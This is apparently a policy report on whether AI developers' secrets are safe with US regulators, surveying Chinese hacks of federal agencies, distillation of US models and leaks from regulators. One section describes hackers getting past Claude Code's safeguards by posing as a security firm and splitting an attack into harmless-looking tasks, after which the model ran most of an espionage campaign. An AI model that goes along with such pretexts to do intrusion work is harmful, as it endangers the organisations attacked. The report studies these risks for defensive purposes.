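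A description of a developer's security would mainly help a thief steal something else. An intruder who knew where a company kept its weights, who could access them and which defences it had not yet installed would already have much of the information needed to plan a break-in. The developer can respond by changing its defences, but only if it knows the description was stolen. Some defences, such as the design of a data centre, are also harder to change than a password.

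Test results vary the most in their value to a thief. In April 2026, when Anthropic had not made its Mythos model widely available, Lohn told the commission that China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. A thief could learn part of that from a government test report without stealing the model. Once a model is on sale, foreign governments can run many of the tests themselves, so the scores lose most of their value. A report is more dangerous if it includes the exact requests that got a model to help with an attack, and an agency should protect such a report as it would an undisclosed vulnerability.

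Toner thinks companies could disclose most of what the public and government need to know without damaging their competitiveness, if they did so appropriately. Besides test results, Toner's list includes the goals developers train models to pursue, their reasons for thinking their precautions are sufficient, and how far they use AI to automate their own research. The list overlaps very little with the secrets a rival would need to build a competing model, so regulators can learn a lot without holding the material at the top of the ranking. However, Toner is mainly considering harm from competitors, and someone planning an attack might value a test report more than a competitor would.

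Leaked incident reports would mostly harm a company's reputation, and they may help people who are suing it. They are most useful to attackers when they are new, because the developer may not have fixed the problem yet. Rules that require a report within a day or two therefore give the regulator the report when a leak would do the most harm. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking for a brief warning first and collecting the technical details once the developer has fixed the problem.

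Plans for buying chips or launching products come last. A rival could use them to time its own launch and an investor could trade on them, but they lose most of their value when the company announces them. Chip designs are more sensitive, but Toner notes that they are of limited use to a thief without access to the most advanced factories, most of which are run by one Taiwanese company.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

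A vulnerability report can be very valuable. In 2026, tests of unreleased models led researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately, to mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography that the internet relies on. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and lets a computer check that a website or software is genuine. Both companies reported the flaws to the US government.

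*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the two companies had been talking privately with the government since the summer. Google was also involved, to a lesser extent. The companies told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

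The public learned of the discoveries on December 2, when the NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. It advised the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. In a separate statement that day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported the call to move faster.

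The announcement was confusing, partly because Anthropic had published separate research two days earlier on theoretical weaknesses in two of the new post-quantum methods. Outside cryptographers did not think that research threatened any system in use. The discoveries behind the NSA's warning concern older methods and remain secret. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, found that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or explained whether the discoveries broke them or only weakened some of the assumptions behind them.

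On December 3, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also wanted them to limit any later work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

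*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) says Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA had already shut down the companies' work on the subject and had proposed rules for any work that continued. Researchers would need security clearances, and the agency would get a "first look" at their findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the rules might limit commercial customers' ability to search for cryptographic weaknesses with AI.

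The NSA pushed back on the reports on December 8 (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). Several news organisations have now reported some kind of request, so the NSA probably did make one, but its terms are uncertain.

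The companies gave their own account in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). They said that the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The companies did not mention a pause. They defended this kind of testing as a way to give defenders time, and warned that "American labs are not the only research labs".

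### Why a spy would want the report

The report is most valuable before people replace the affected systems, which will take years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new methods by the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin report that a June executive order requires federal agencies to move their most important systems in stages by 2030 and 2031, and to finish by 2035. The government's standards institute has since said it will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the old methods. Some equipment may never get an update because its cryptography is built into the hardware, and the NSA warned that owners may have to replace it.

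Replacing a system does not protect messages that a spy has already copied. The NSA said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. If a stolen report led to a working attack, a foreign intelligence service could use it on years of recorded messages. The service would also have good reason to keep the attack secret, since any sign that it could read the messages would make its targets replace their systems sooner.

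Even without a finished attack, a report could show a foreign team which mathematics to study and that there was something to find, which would save them a lot of searching. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work for this purpose. They seem to have meant theft from the companies, but a detailed report in a government file would carry much the same risk.

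But Chinese researchers may find the weaknesses without stealing anything. If their models are only about half a year behind, a theft might bring the discovery forward by months rather than years. A few months could still matter a great deal to people whose messages are at risk. Secrecy can only delay the discovery, though, and it will do little good in the end unless people use the delay to replace their systems.

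More people also learned of the discoveries. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing too, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026). Soghoian adds that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable which standard the discovery affected. Neither the government nor the companies have confirmed this, and the source could have worked for the government, one of the companies, or someone they briefed.

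The secret held fairly well. VandeHei says it lasted for months, and the technical details are still unpublished. But the government and the companies had to reveal that a weakness existed in order to persuade people to act, which gave foreign researchers a reason to look for one.

Withholding the details also has drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was, while cryptocurrency prices plunged. Soghoian worries that panicked organisations will replace their cryptography too hastily and bring down important systems. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. The agency breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has its own use for the information companies give it.

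### Evidence of Chinese demand

The best public evidence that Chinese organisations want American AI know-how concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published a report of attempts to distil their models or sent one to Congress. Anthropic's was the most detailed. According to Toner, Anthropic identified more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges that it judged to be distillation by three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

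Just Security reports that commercial go-betweens in these campaigns ran networks of fraudulent accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with unrelated ones to avoid detection. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones appeared within hours. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on coding and using software tools. DeepSeek used Anthropic's model, Claude, to grade answers while training its own model. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek's employees had also found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

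The White House made the same accusation on April 23, in the memo on "industrial-scale" campaigns written by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios said that the resulting models could not do everything the originals did, but that their makers could sell them for less. He also said that distillation let the makers remove the originals' security protections. The article included no response from the Chinese government.

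Toner considers the evidence that Chinese companies distil American models strong, but nobody outside those companies knows how much it helps them. Toner warns against assuming that China's progress rests on theft, because Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative" and several other factors matter at least as much. It is unclear whether the companies coordinated with one another or had help from their government. Distillation broke the American companies' terms of service, but Lohn says it may not have broken US law. Just Security acknowledges that American developers face a charge of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, often in ways that may have broken rules.

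China's demand for American AI also has limits. Lohn points out that China blocks American AI services and, by April, had bought none of the chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. Chinese developers have concentrated on cheap models that are good enough for many uses. But Lohn thinks the motive for theft is growing, because the best American models now offer an advantage in cyber operations.

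Distillation gives a developer a model's answers but not its weights, and it works only on models the developer can reach through an account. An agency that held weights, or had access to an unreleased model, would therefore have something a thief could not get through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

All of these campaigns targeted companies, as did the other thefts in Toner's testimony. For example, an intruder gained access to OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, Linwei Ding took secrets from Google, and hackers seized four terabytes of data in 2026 from Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. Neither Toner nor Lohn cites a case in which someone stole an AI developer's files from a government agency. That is only mildly reassuring, because US agencies have been testing the leading developers' unreleased models for only about two years, and a theft by a foreign intelligence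 service could still be undiscovered.

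## How has the Chinese state broken into US agencies?

Hackers whom American officials or security firms link to China have been breaking into US agencies for at least twenty years. In the public cases, the systems they reached were nearly always unclassified, and they often got in through a supplier. Their victims include the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments, all of which receive information from AI developers or would under current plans and proposals.

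| Became public | Victim | Way in | Time before discovery | Who blames China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Commerce Department's export control bureau | Hidden software on staff computers | Unknown | Officials traced the attack to servers in China but did not accuse the government |
| 2015 | Office of Personnel Management | A contractor's login | About 11 months | The intelligence chief called China the "leading suspect" |
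| 2023 | State and Commerce departments | Forged proof of identity for Microsoft email | About a month | Microsoft and a federal review board |
| 2024 | Treasury | A stolen key to a supplier's support service | Up to about three months | The Treasury and the Justice Department |
| 2024–25 | Telephone companies; one state's Army National Guard | Routers and other network equipment | About nine months at the National Guard | The FBI and CISA; a leaked Homeland Security memo for the National Guard |
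| 2025 | Energy Department and others | Flaws in SharePoint software | Days | Microsoft |
| August 2026 | NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and others | Various, including attacks on remote-access software | Not public | The Justice Department and the FBI |
| Late 2026 | CIA, FBI and Agriculture Department | An AI hacking tool; details not public | Not public | Unnamed officials, in the New York Times |

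### Export controls and personnel files

In July 2006 a senior official at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office, could not log in to an account. Investigators found that attackers had planted software on more than 30 computers to control them remotely. The bureau later proposed to collect quarterly reports from AI developers.

That October, The Washington Post reported that the bureau had cut employees off from normal internet use for more than a month and was replacing hundreds of computers. A Commerce spokesman said there was no evidence that the bureau had lost any data. But officials who testified to a House subcommittee in 2007 could not determine when the attackers had first got in, so the lack of evidence of theft was not very reassuring. The attack came through servers in China, which does not establish who was behind it.

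The loss at the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, was far larger. A House committee's 2016 report, *The OPM Data Breach*, describes two groups of intruders. The agency learned of the first in March 2014 and watched them for about two months before expelling them. By then they had taken manuals and other documents about the agency's computer systems. Meanwhile, a second group had logged in with details stolen from KeyPoint, a company that carried out background checks for the government. The agency didn't notice this group when it expelled the first, and they stayed until April 2015.

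The second group copied background-check records on about 21.5 million people. The files included many of the long forms that applicants for security clearances fill in about their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and mental health. The hackers also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints and personnel records on 4.2 million people. Even if unclassified, these records could help a foreign intelligence service recognise American spies working under false names or find people to recruit.

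The theft of the manuals is also a warning for AI regulators, because an agency that collects descriptions of how developers guard their models would hold similar documents about several companies.

### Government email in Microsoft's cloud

In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read American officials' email by forging login tokens, without stealing their passwords. A token is a small file that proves who a user is, and the service that issues it signs it with a secret key so that nobody else can make one. Storm-0558 had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's systems, business and government email also accepted tokens signed with that key.

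The hackers broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Their victims included Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador in Beijing, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose department was restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June, about a month after it began. It had paid for more detailed activity records than Microsoft's standard service provided and had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. Without those records, it might have discovered the intrusion much later.

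The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts set up to study major incidents, concluded in April 2024 that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had left the old key active and had not detected its theft. The company could not work out how the hackers got the key, and it took months to correct a public explanation that it no longer believed.

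The board judged that Storm-0558 was spying for China. This is one of the firmest public attributions, because the board could question the supplier, the victims and the government's own investigators, and then publish a detailed account. There may be fewer such accounts in future, because the Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Salt Typhoon.

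This attack did not require a mistake by any official at State or Commerce. A government testing centre that discusses unreleased models over a commercial email service would likewise depend on its supplier's security.

### The Treasury and its investment reviews

The Treasury learned on December 8, 2024 that hackers had reached its computers through BeyondTrust, a company whose software lets support staff operate a user's computer remotely. The hackers had stolen a key that protected the service and used it to get into employees' workstations. The Treasury told senators that the hackers had obtained unclassified documents and that the evidence pointed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Prosecutors later said the intrusion took place between about September and December.

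In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai hacker whom it linked to both the intrusion and the Ministry of State Security. The Justice Department announced charges against Yin that March. These official accusations name a person, which makes them firmer than most, but no court has tested them at trial.

Press reports are the main source on what the hackers were looking for. CNN reported that they breached the office that supports the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can recommend that the president block a foreign purchase of an American company on security grounds. Companies give the committee confidential details of their technology, owners and customers. Bloomberg reported that the hackers got into more than 400 computers and over 3,000 files, including material on sanctions and foreign investment. Neither report established that they took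 a particular company's filing.

This case is the closest to what AI developers fear, because the office reads companies' secrets to make decisions that matter to China. Under Executive Order 14409, the Treasury also has a leading role in the clearinghouse for unpatched software flaws.

### Salt Typhoon and SharePoint

A group that Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon broke into major American telephone and internet companies. Its victims were mostly private, but it reached government information through them. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said that hackers affiliated with the PRC had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mainly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders. A foreign spy could use such information to learn whom the FBI was watching.

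The group also got into at least one military organisation. It "extensively compromised" the network of one state's Army National Guard between March and December 2024, according to a Homeland Security memo that the government had not meant to publish and that NBC News reported in July 2025. The group took administrators' login details, network diagrams and data that the Guard exchanged with its counterparts in every other state.

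The SharePoint attacks of July 2025 moved much faster. SharePoint is Microsoft software for storing and sharing documents, and the attackers exploited flaws in copies that organisations ran on their own servers. Microsoft issued a fix on July 8, but it was incomplete and the attackers got around it. Microsoft attributed attacks to two Chinese state groups and, with less confidence, to a third group based in China.

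The Energy Department confirmed that the attacks had affected it, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons. It said the damage was minimal because most of its staff used Microsoft's cloud service instead. Two years earlier, attackers had broken in through the cloud, so an agency cannot protect its files simply by moving them there or keeping them on its own machines.

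Bloomberg reported that Microsoft also investigated whether details of the SharePoint flaws had leaked from a programme that gives security companies early warning. Nobody has publicly confirmed a leak, but Microsoft later limited what it shared with some Chinese participants. The new federal clearinghouse will face the same risk of leaks, because it has to tell many organisations about a flaw before all of them can fix it.

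### The Nanjing contractor

On August 26, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it and the FBI had seized the internet domains behind two hacking platforms called QScan and QTRouter. According to court documents unsealed in California, a state-sponsored group known as QTFY created and ran both. Its members worked for a private company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. The department listed among its victims:

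- NASA;
- the Federal Reserve;
- the Energy Department;
- the Justice Department itself;
- the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Institutes of Health;
- the Senate.

QScan searched the internet for vulnerable devices, such as home routers and security cameras, and infected them automatically (Greig, 2026, *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*). QTRouter then sent the hackers' traffic through the infected devices, so an attack seemed to come from another country or even from someone near the victim. Blocking every connection from China would therefore have given an agency little protection.

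The Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army were the main users of the platforms, according to an FBI affidavit that Greig quotes. Brett Leatherman, an assistant director of the FBI, said that QTFY "sells stolen data and hacking services to Chinese military and intelligence agencies". The FBI added that the company also had customers outside the Chinese government but did not identify them.

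This company's business resembles that of i-Soon, the contractor that American prosecutors charged in 2025, but this company also gave its clients a way to hide. When several clients attack through the same infected routers, investigators may identify the network without learning which client chose the target.

The case has a better public record than most because investigators had to set out their evidence in a sworn affidavit before a court would authorise the seizure. But a judge authorises a seizure without hearing the other side's case, and the list of victims leaves a lot out. In 2019, in one of the earliest incidents the FBI investigated, hackers tried to exploit a flaw in Pulse Secure, which NASA employees used to connect from outside the office. Investigators traced the internet addresses behind the attempt to locations and email addresses in China, but the attempt does not prove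 that NASA lost any files. Greig also notes that the affidavit leaves unclear which senators or committees the hackers attacked in 2026.

ABC News' *FBI says Chinese hacking group targeted government agencies, hospitals and military* (2026) puts the number of American targets in the hundreds. The FBI had been investigating the group's infrastructure since 2018, but the attacks continued. Investigators may have had good reasons to watch it for so long.

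The seizure disabled both platforms because their software was hard-coded to use the seized domains to communicate and check users' identities, but the contractor could build replacements. US authorities had already disrupted networks of infected devices used by two other Chinese groups, Volt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon, in 2024 and removed Chinese surveillance software from thousands of computers in 2025.

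### The breaches of late 2026

News of breaches or disruption at several agencies came out within a few days in November 2026. Sources told CNN and the Associated Press that hackers had attacked the FBI's National Crime Information Center on November 19, according to *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026). Police across the country use this database to check for warrants, fugitives and missing people. The Agriculture Department was having trouble with systems that help it pay farmers.

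Stevenson (2026) pointed out in *Cyberattacks disrupt US Government systems as FBI probes suspected breach* that two days after the reported attack on the FBI, nobody had publicly established a connection between these incidents. It was unclear who had broken into the crime database or whether they had copied or changed anything. A former FBI official told CNN that attackers might threaten the accuracy of the records as well as their secrecy. AI regulators have a similar problem, since an intruder could make a dangerous model look safe by altering a test result, without leaking anything.

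On November 24 the New York Times reported a breach of a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse public and commercial information. A source told Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, that the hack did not involve classified networks and that exposure was limited. Sources gave DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, much the same account, and Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026) relays similar assurances from unnamed officials at both agencies. All of these people had an interest in making the breach sound minor, although their accounts are consistent.

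On December 4, the Times reported that hackers tied to China were "most likely responsible" for several of the intrusions, as quoted in Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026). The hackers had used an AI tool called Artex. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that confidence in China's involvement varied by agency. Early signs had pointed to China in the breach of the intelligence system, and officials had since become more confident. Some officials and experts thought that hackers linked to China were likely responsible for the breaches of the FBI database and the Agriculture Department.

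These press reports rely largely on unnamed officials. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) says that, by that evening, none of the three agencies had publicly confirmed who was responsible, and neither had the intelligence director's office. It was also unclear how serious the breaches were and whether the hackers had done more than probe for easy openings. The White House and the FBI did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, and CISA declined to comment, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

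CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert first issued on November 30, confirms that the agency responded to "numerous incidents" involving Artex and similar tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. It does not name the victims or attribute the incidents to any country.

China was not responsible for every breach that autumn. The departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation and Justice and the federal courts also disclosed incidents (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Most of these have no public link to China, and criminals use the same AI tools.

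### How AI lets hackers attack more targets

In November 2025, Anthropic gave the first detailed public account of a Chinese espionage campaign carried out mostly by AI. The company said it had detected the campaign that September and had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind it. The hackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a few cases.

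People chose the targets and built a system that gave Claude its instructions. They got around its safeguards by telling it that it worked for a legitimate security company and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by how useful it seemed. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

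Claude sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic named no victims, and some security researchers complained that it had released too little technical evidence for others to verify its account. Unlike outsiders, Anthropic could see what the hackers asked Claude to do, but it also sells AI for cyber defence, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

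Artex made such automation much easier to obtain. A Chinese engineer released it in the summer of 2026 as a tool for defenders, and hackers adapted it. It relies on outside AI models, according to an FBI advisory that Constantin describes. The engineer took the public code down in October, but copies and altered versions still circulate. The FBI says Artex lets people with little technical skill run complicated attacks on several targets at once, Greig reports.

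In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that a group connected to China had used Artex against more than 200 organisations worldwide, according to IANS. They included foreign ministries, telephone companies, and American chip companies, defence firms and think tanks. The total is nearly seven times the number in Anthropic's case, though the comparison is rough because these may be different groups, with different resources, working over different lengths of time. But CISA also finds that the tools increase the number of organisations hackers target and the variety of ways they try to get in. It finds no change in the underlying methods or the sorts of weakness they exploit.

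The hackers also work faster. Microsoft says that Artex can go from first examining a target to gaining lasting, privileged access in minutes, depending on the setup and the target's defences. Greig reports that Canadian officials dealt with incidents in which hackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it. An agency that reviews its alerts the next morning would be too late to prevent such access.

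Users of such tools gain speed by "trading off on stealth" and depth, according to Joe Lin, chief executive of Twenty, which makes offensive cyber tools for the United States (quoted by Constantin). Artex typically tries large numbers of known flaws that the victim has not fixed, which makes its attacks easier to detect. CISA therefore advises defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity and disabled security software. Fixing known flaws promptly would block many of these attacks, but perhaps not all. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers used Cairn, another AI tool, to find what may have been a previously unknown flaw while breaking into universities in Asia.

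Quick, easily detected attacks threaten AI developers' documents more than their model weights, because weights take much longer to copy and defenders would have a better chance of noticing the theft in time to stop it.

Automation also makes obscurity less of a protection for small offices. When skilled hackers had to spend weeks on each target, a state emergency office or a testing centre with a $10 million budget might not have been worth the effort. If hackers can use an AI tool to try to break into hundreds of organisations with little effort, they no longer have to decide first which ones matter.

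### What Beijing says, and how far to trust the attributions

Beijing denies all of this. After the December report, Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the Times that China opposes using cybersecurity issues to "smear China", according to IANS. He also called for countries to work together on new rules for AI and cybersecurity. Chinese officials had earlier called the Treasury accusation groundless, and after the 2023 email thefts the foreign ministry described the United States as the world's biggest hacking empire. In December 2015, the state news agency Xinhua said the theft from the Office of Personnel Management had turned out to be a criminal case, not a state-sponsored attack. The Washington Post, citing US officials, reported that China had arrested a few hackers who Beijing said were connected to the theft.

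Outsiders can learn very little from the denials, since Beijing makes them whether the evidence is weak or strong. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported one possible exception. It said that at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had linked intrusions into American infrastructure to US support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as an indirect admission. The remarks concerned Volt Typhoon, not any of the thefts from agencies described here.

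China's complaint about American hacking has some basis. Shortly before meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, President Trump told Fox News, "We spy on China; they spy on us," according to IANS. That makes it harder for Washington to present espionage as an outrage, but it doesn't weaken the evidence of Chinese espionage.

American attributions have weaknesses too. Agencies often withhold their best evidence because publishing it could show hackers how to avoid detection. Diplomacy can also affect when a government accuses another country, so a lack of official blame may reflect either doubt or caution. The Obama administration never formally accused Beijing of the 2015 theft, although James Clapper, the intelligence chief, had called China the leading suspect.

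The use of Artex is poor evidence of Chinese state involvement on its own. According to Microsoft, both criminals and Chinese state groups, including Salt Typhoon, have used it. The nationality of the engineer who made it proves nothing about its users. Investigators need other clues, such as the servers the hackers used. Constantin reports that SpyCloud, a security company in Texas, gave the Times its research on a server the hackers appeared to have rented.

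The public case against China is strongest for the 2023 email thefts, the Treasury intrusion and QTFY, where official bodies have publicly made specific accusations. It is weaker for the FBI and Agriculture Department breaches of 2026, where it rests on what officials and experts told journalists. It is weakest for the 2006 attack on the export bureau, where the public evidence is little more than the location of some servers. Even if one or two of the weaker attributions are wrong, the stronger cases show that Chinese state hackers can get into American agencies.

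### Suppliers, email and equipment at the edge

In several of these cases, the agency's own defences mattered less than a supplier's. Hackers got into the personnel office with a login stolen from KeyPoint, into government email with a key stolen from Microsoft, and into the Treasury's support service with a key stolen from BeyondTrust. An agency can require its suppliers to meet a standard, but it may not learn that a supplier has failed until someone else discovers the theft.

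Shared suppliers also make the added risk harder to calculate. The earlier illustration, in which an agency added 4.5 percentage points to a developer's 10% chance of losing a secret, treated the two risks as independent. Suppose instead that the agency could lose the secret only when a supplier it shared with the developer failed, and that any such failure also exposed the developer's copy. The agency would then add no risk, and the chance of a loss would stay at 10%. Real cases will usually fall between these two. If the agency uses suppliers that the developer does not, such as a separate remote-support company, it adds new risks.

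Hackers have also targeted edge devices, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet, such as routers and the remote-access product at NASA. These devices have to accept connections from outside, and they often cannot run the security software that protects ordinary computers. Servers that an organisation leaves open to the internet, such as the SharePoint servers attacked in 2025, are similarly exposed.

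The hackers stole email in 2023, and email may be the easiest thing to overlook in AI oversight. An agency could keep a developer's formal report in a locked-down system while its staff discuss the findings, attach drafts and ask the developer questions by ordinary email. Someone who broke into those mailboxes might learn what they wanted without getting the report itself.

How quickly an agency detects a theft depends a good deal on who is monitoring its systems. The State Department caught Storm-0558 because it had paid for better logs, but the Treasury learned from a supplier that it had been breached. The personnel office was watching one group of hackers while another went undetected. A company that shares secrets with an agency should not assume that the agency would discover a theft in time to warn it.

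Several of the targets made or carried out economic decisions about China. The export bureau controlled technology sales, Raimondo oversaw those controls, and the Treasury offices dealt with foreign investment and sanctions. Beijing would also be interested in the files of an agency that regulates AI, since they might show which American models are the most capable and what the government plans to restrict. Other victims, such as the Agriculture Department and the National Institutes of Health, fit this pattern less well. Some hackers steal data first and look for a buyer later, so they may choose victims more for their weak defences than to serve anyone's plans.

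No public account of these cases mentions hackers stealing an AI developer's files from an agency, but officials have not fully described what the hackers saw in the recent cases.

### Unclassified and classified systems

In these cases, the hackers had much less success against classified systems than unclassified ones. The Treasury documents, the 2023 emails and the background-check files were all unclassified. The Energy Department confirmed in 2025 that its nuclear weapons agency had been affected, but the press reported that the hackers had not obtained classified information. The assurances about the CIA breach were similar.

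Part of the reason is that the government keeps classified networks apart from the public internet, while many unclassified systems need a connection to do their work. The breached intelligence system, for example, had to collect news, satellite images and commercial data from outside. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that the material itself was not secret, but that seeing what analysts searched for would reveal "U.S. intelligence priorities and blind spots". Similarly, a record of which models an AI testing office had examined, and which dangers it had tested for, could be valuable even without the test results.

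The public record probably makes classified systems look somewhat safer than they are, because a breach of one would be secret and the government has little reason to announce it. In 2008, malicious software spread from an infected memory stick into classified US military networks, but the Pentagon did not officially describe the attack until 2010. Officials have linked it to Russia. People with access to classified systems can also steal from them. Starks mentions a recent intrusion affecting the NSA, the agency that decides which AI models the government should examine, but does not say who was responsible or what kind of system was involved.

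The security of AI developers' material therefore depends heavily on which network receives it. If the NSA examines a model on a classified system, Chinese hackers would have to breach that system, which they have not publicly been shown to have done in any of these cases. The documents that companies send to the Federal Trade Commission, or to state offices in California and New York, probably sit on ordinary networks much like those that hackers have already entered.

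## How has company information leaked from regulators in other ways?

Criminals, unidentified hackers and agencies' own staff have taken companies' confidential information from regulators, and some has leaked by mistake. Regulators had required companies to submit most of these files, so these losses are a better guide to the risks of AI reporting requirements than most espionage cases are. Officials did not publicly blame China for any of the losses when they disclosed them.

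| Where and when | What happened | Time before discovery | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission, 2016 | A hacker copied unpublished earnings reports | Months, and about another year to spot the illegal trading | At least $4.1 million in illegal profits |
| European Medicines Agency, 2020 | Hackers copied vaccine files | Reportedly more than a month | Files leaked online, some of them altered |
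| CISA's chemical security tool, 2024 | An intruder got in through a remote-access product | Three days | No confirmed theft |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, 2023–25 | An intruder read officials' email | About 21 months | Exposure of banks' confidential information |
| Internal Revenue Service, 2019–20 | A contractor copied tax records | Unclear | Exposure of about 405,000 taxpayers, mostly businesses |
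| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2022–23 | An examiner sent files to a personal email account | About a year | No evidence that the files went further |
| National Labor Relations Board, 2025 | A whistleblower alleged that data had left; the board denied it | Days, by the whistleblower's account | Disputed |
| Federal court hearing a Federal Trade Commission case, 2023 | Microsoft supplied confidential files that the court then published | Days | Product plans became public |
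| CISA, 2025 | The acting director reportedly put contracting files into ChatGPT | Weeks at most | None known |

### Earnings reports, vaccine files and chemical plants

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, runs EDGAR, the online system through which listed companies file their financial reports. The SEC alleges that Oleksandr Ieremenko, a Ukrainian, hacked EDGAR in 2016 and copied earnings results that companies had submitted but not yet published. Some came from test filings, which companies send to check that a document will load properly and which sometimes contained real figures. Ieremenko's associates allegedly traded shares in the short gap before publication, making at least $4.1 million from at least 157 earnings releases between May and October 2016.

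Some SEC officials knew about the breach in 2016 but did not at first connect it to illegal trading, according to *Overseas Traders Face Charges for Hacking SEC's Public Filings Site* (2019). The commission disclosed the breach in September 2017 and sued the alleged hacker and traders in January 2019. Two traders and a company one of them controlled settled with the SEC in November 2020.

These thieves only needed to see a number a few hours early, and did not have to understand the company's technology. An AI regulator could hold information that is just as easy to trade on, such as news that testers have found a serious flaw in a listed company's next model.

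Hackers stole technical documents from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in late 2020, while it was assessing the first COVID-19 vaccines. The EMA found that they had broken into one of its IT applications and mainly looked for data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines. Pfizer and BioNTech said the hackers had accessed documents from their submission for approval, according to Security Affairs' *EMA*. The Hill's *European agency says hackers leaked stolen COVID-19 vaccine data* reports that Moderna later said the agency had told it much the same.

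Some of the documents appeared online in January 2021. The EMA said the hackers had altered some of its emails in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Other leaked material seems to have been genuine. The medical journal BMJ reported that it showed the agency's scientists were worried about the quality of some commercial batches of Pfizer's vaccine. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, citing unnamed sources, reported that Russian spies had been in the agency's systems for more than a month and that Chinese spies had targeted it earlier in 2020. The agency did not confirm this.

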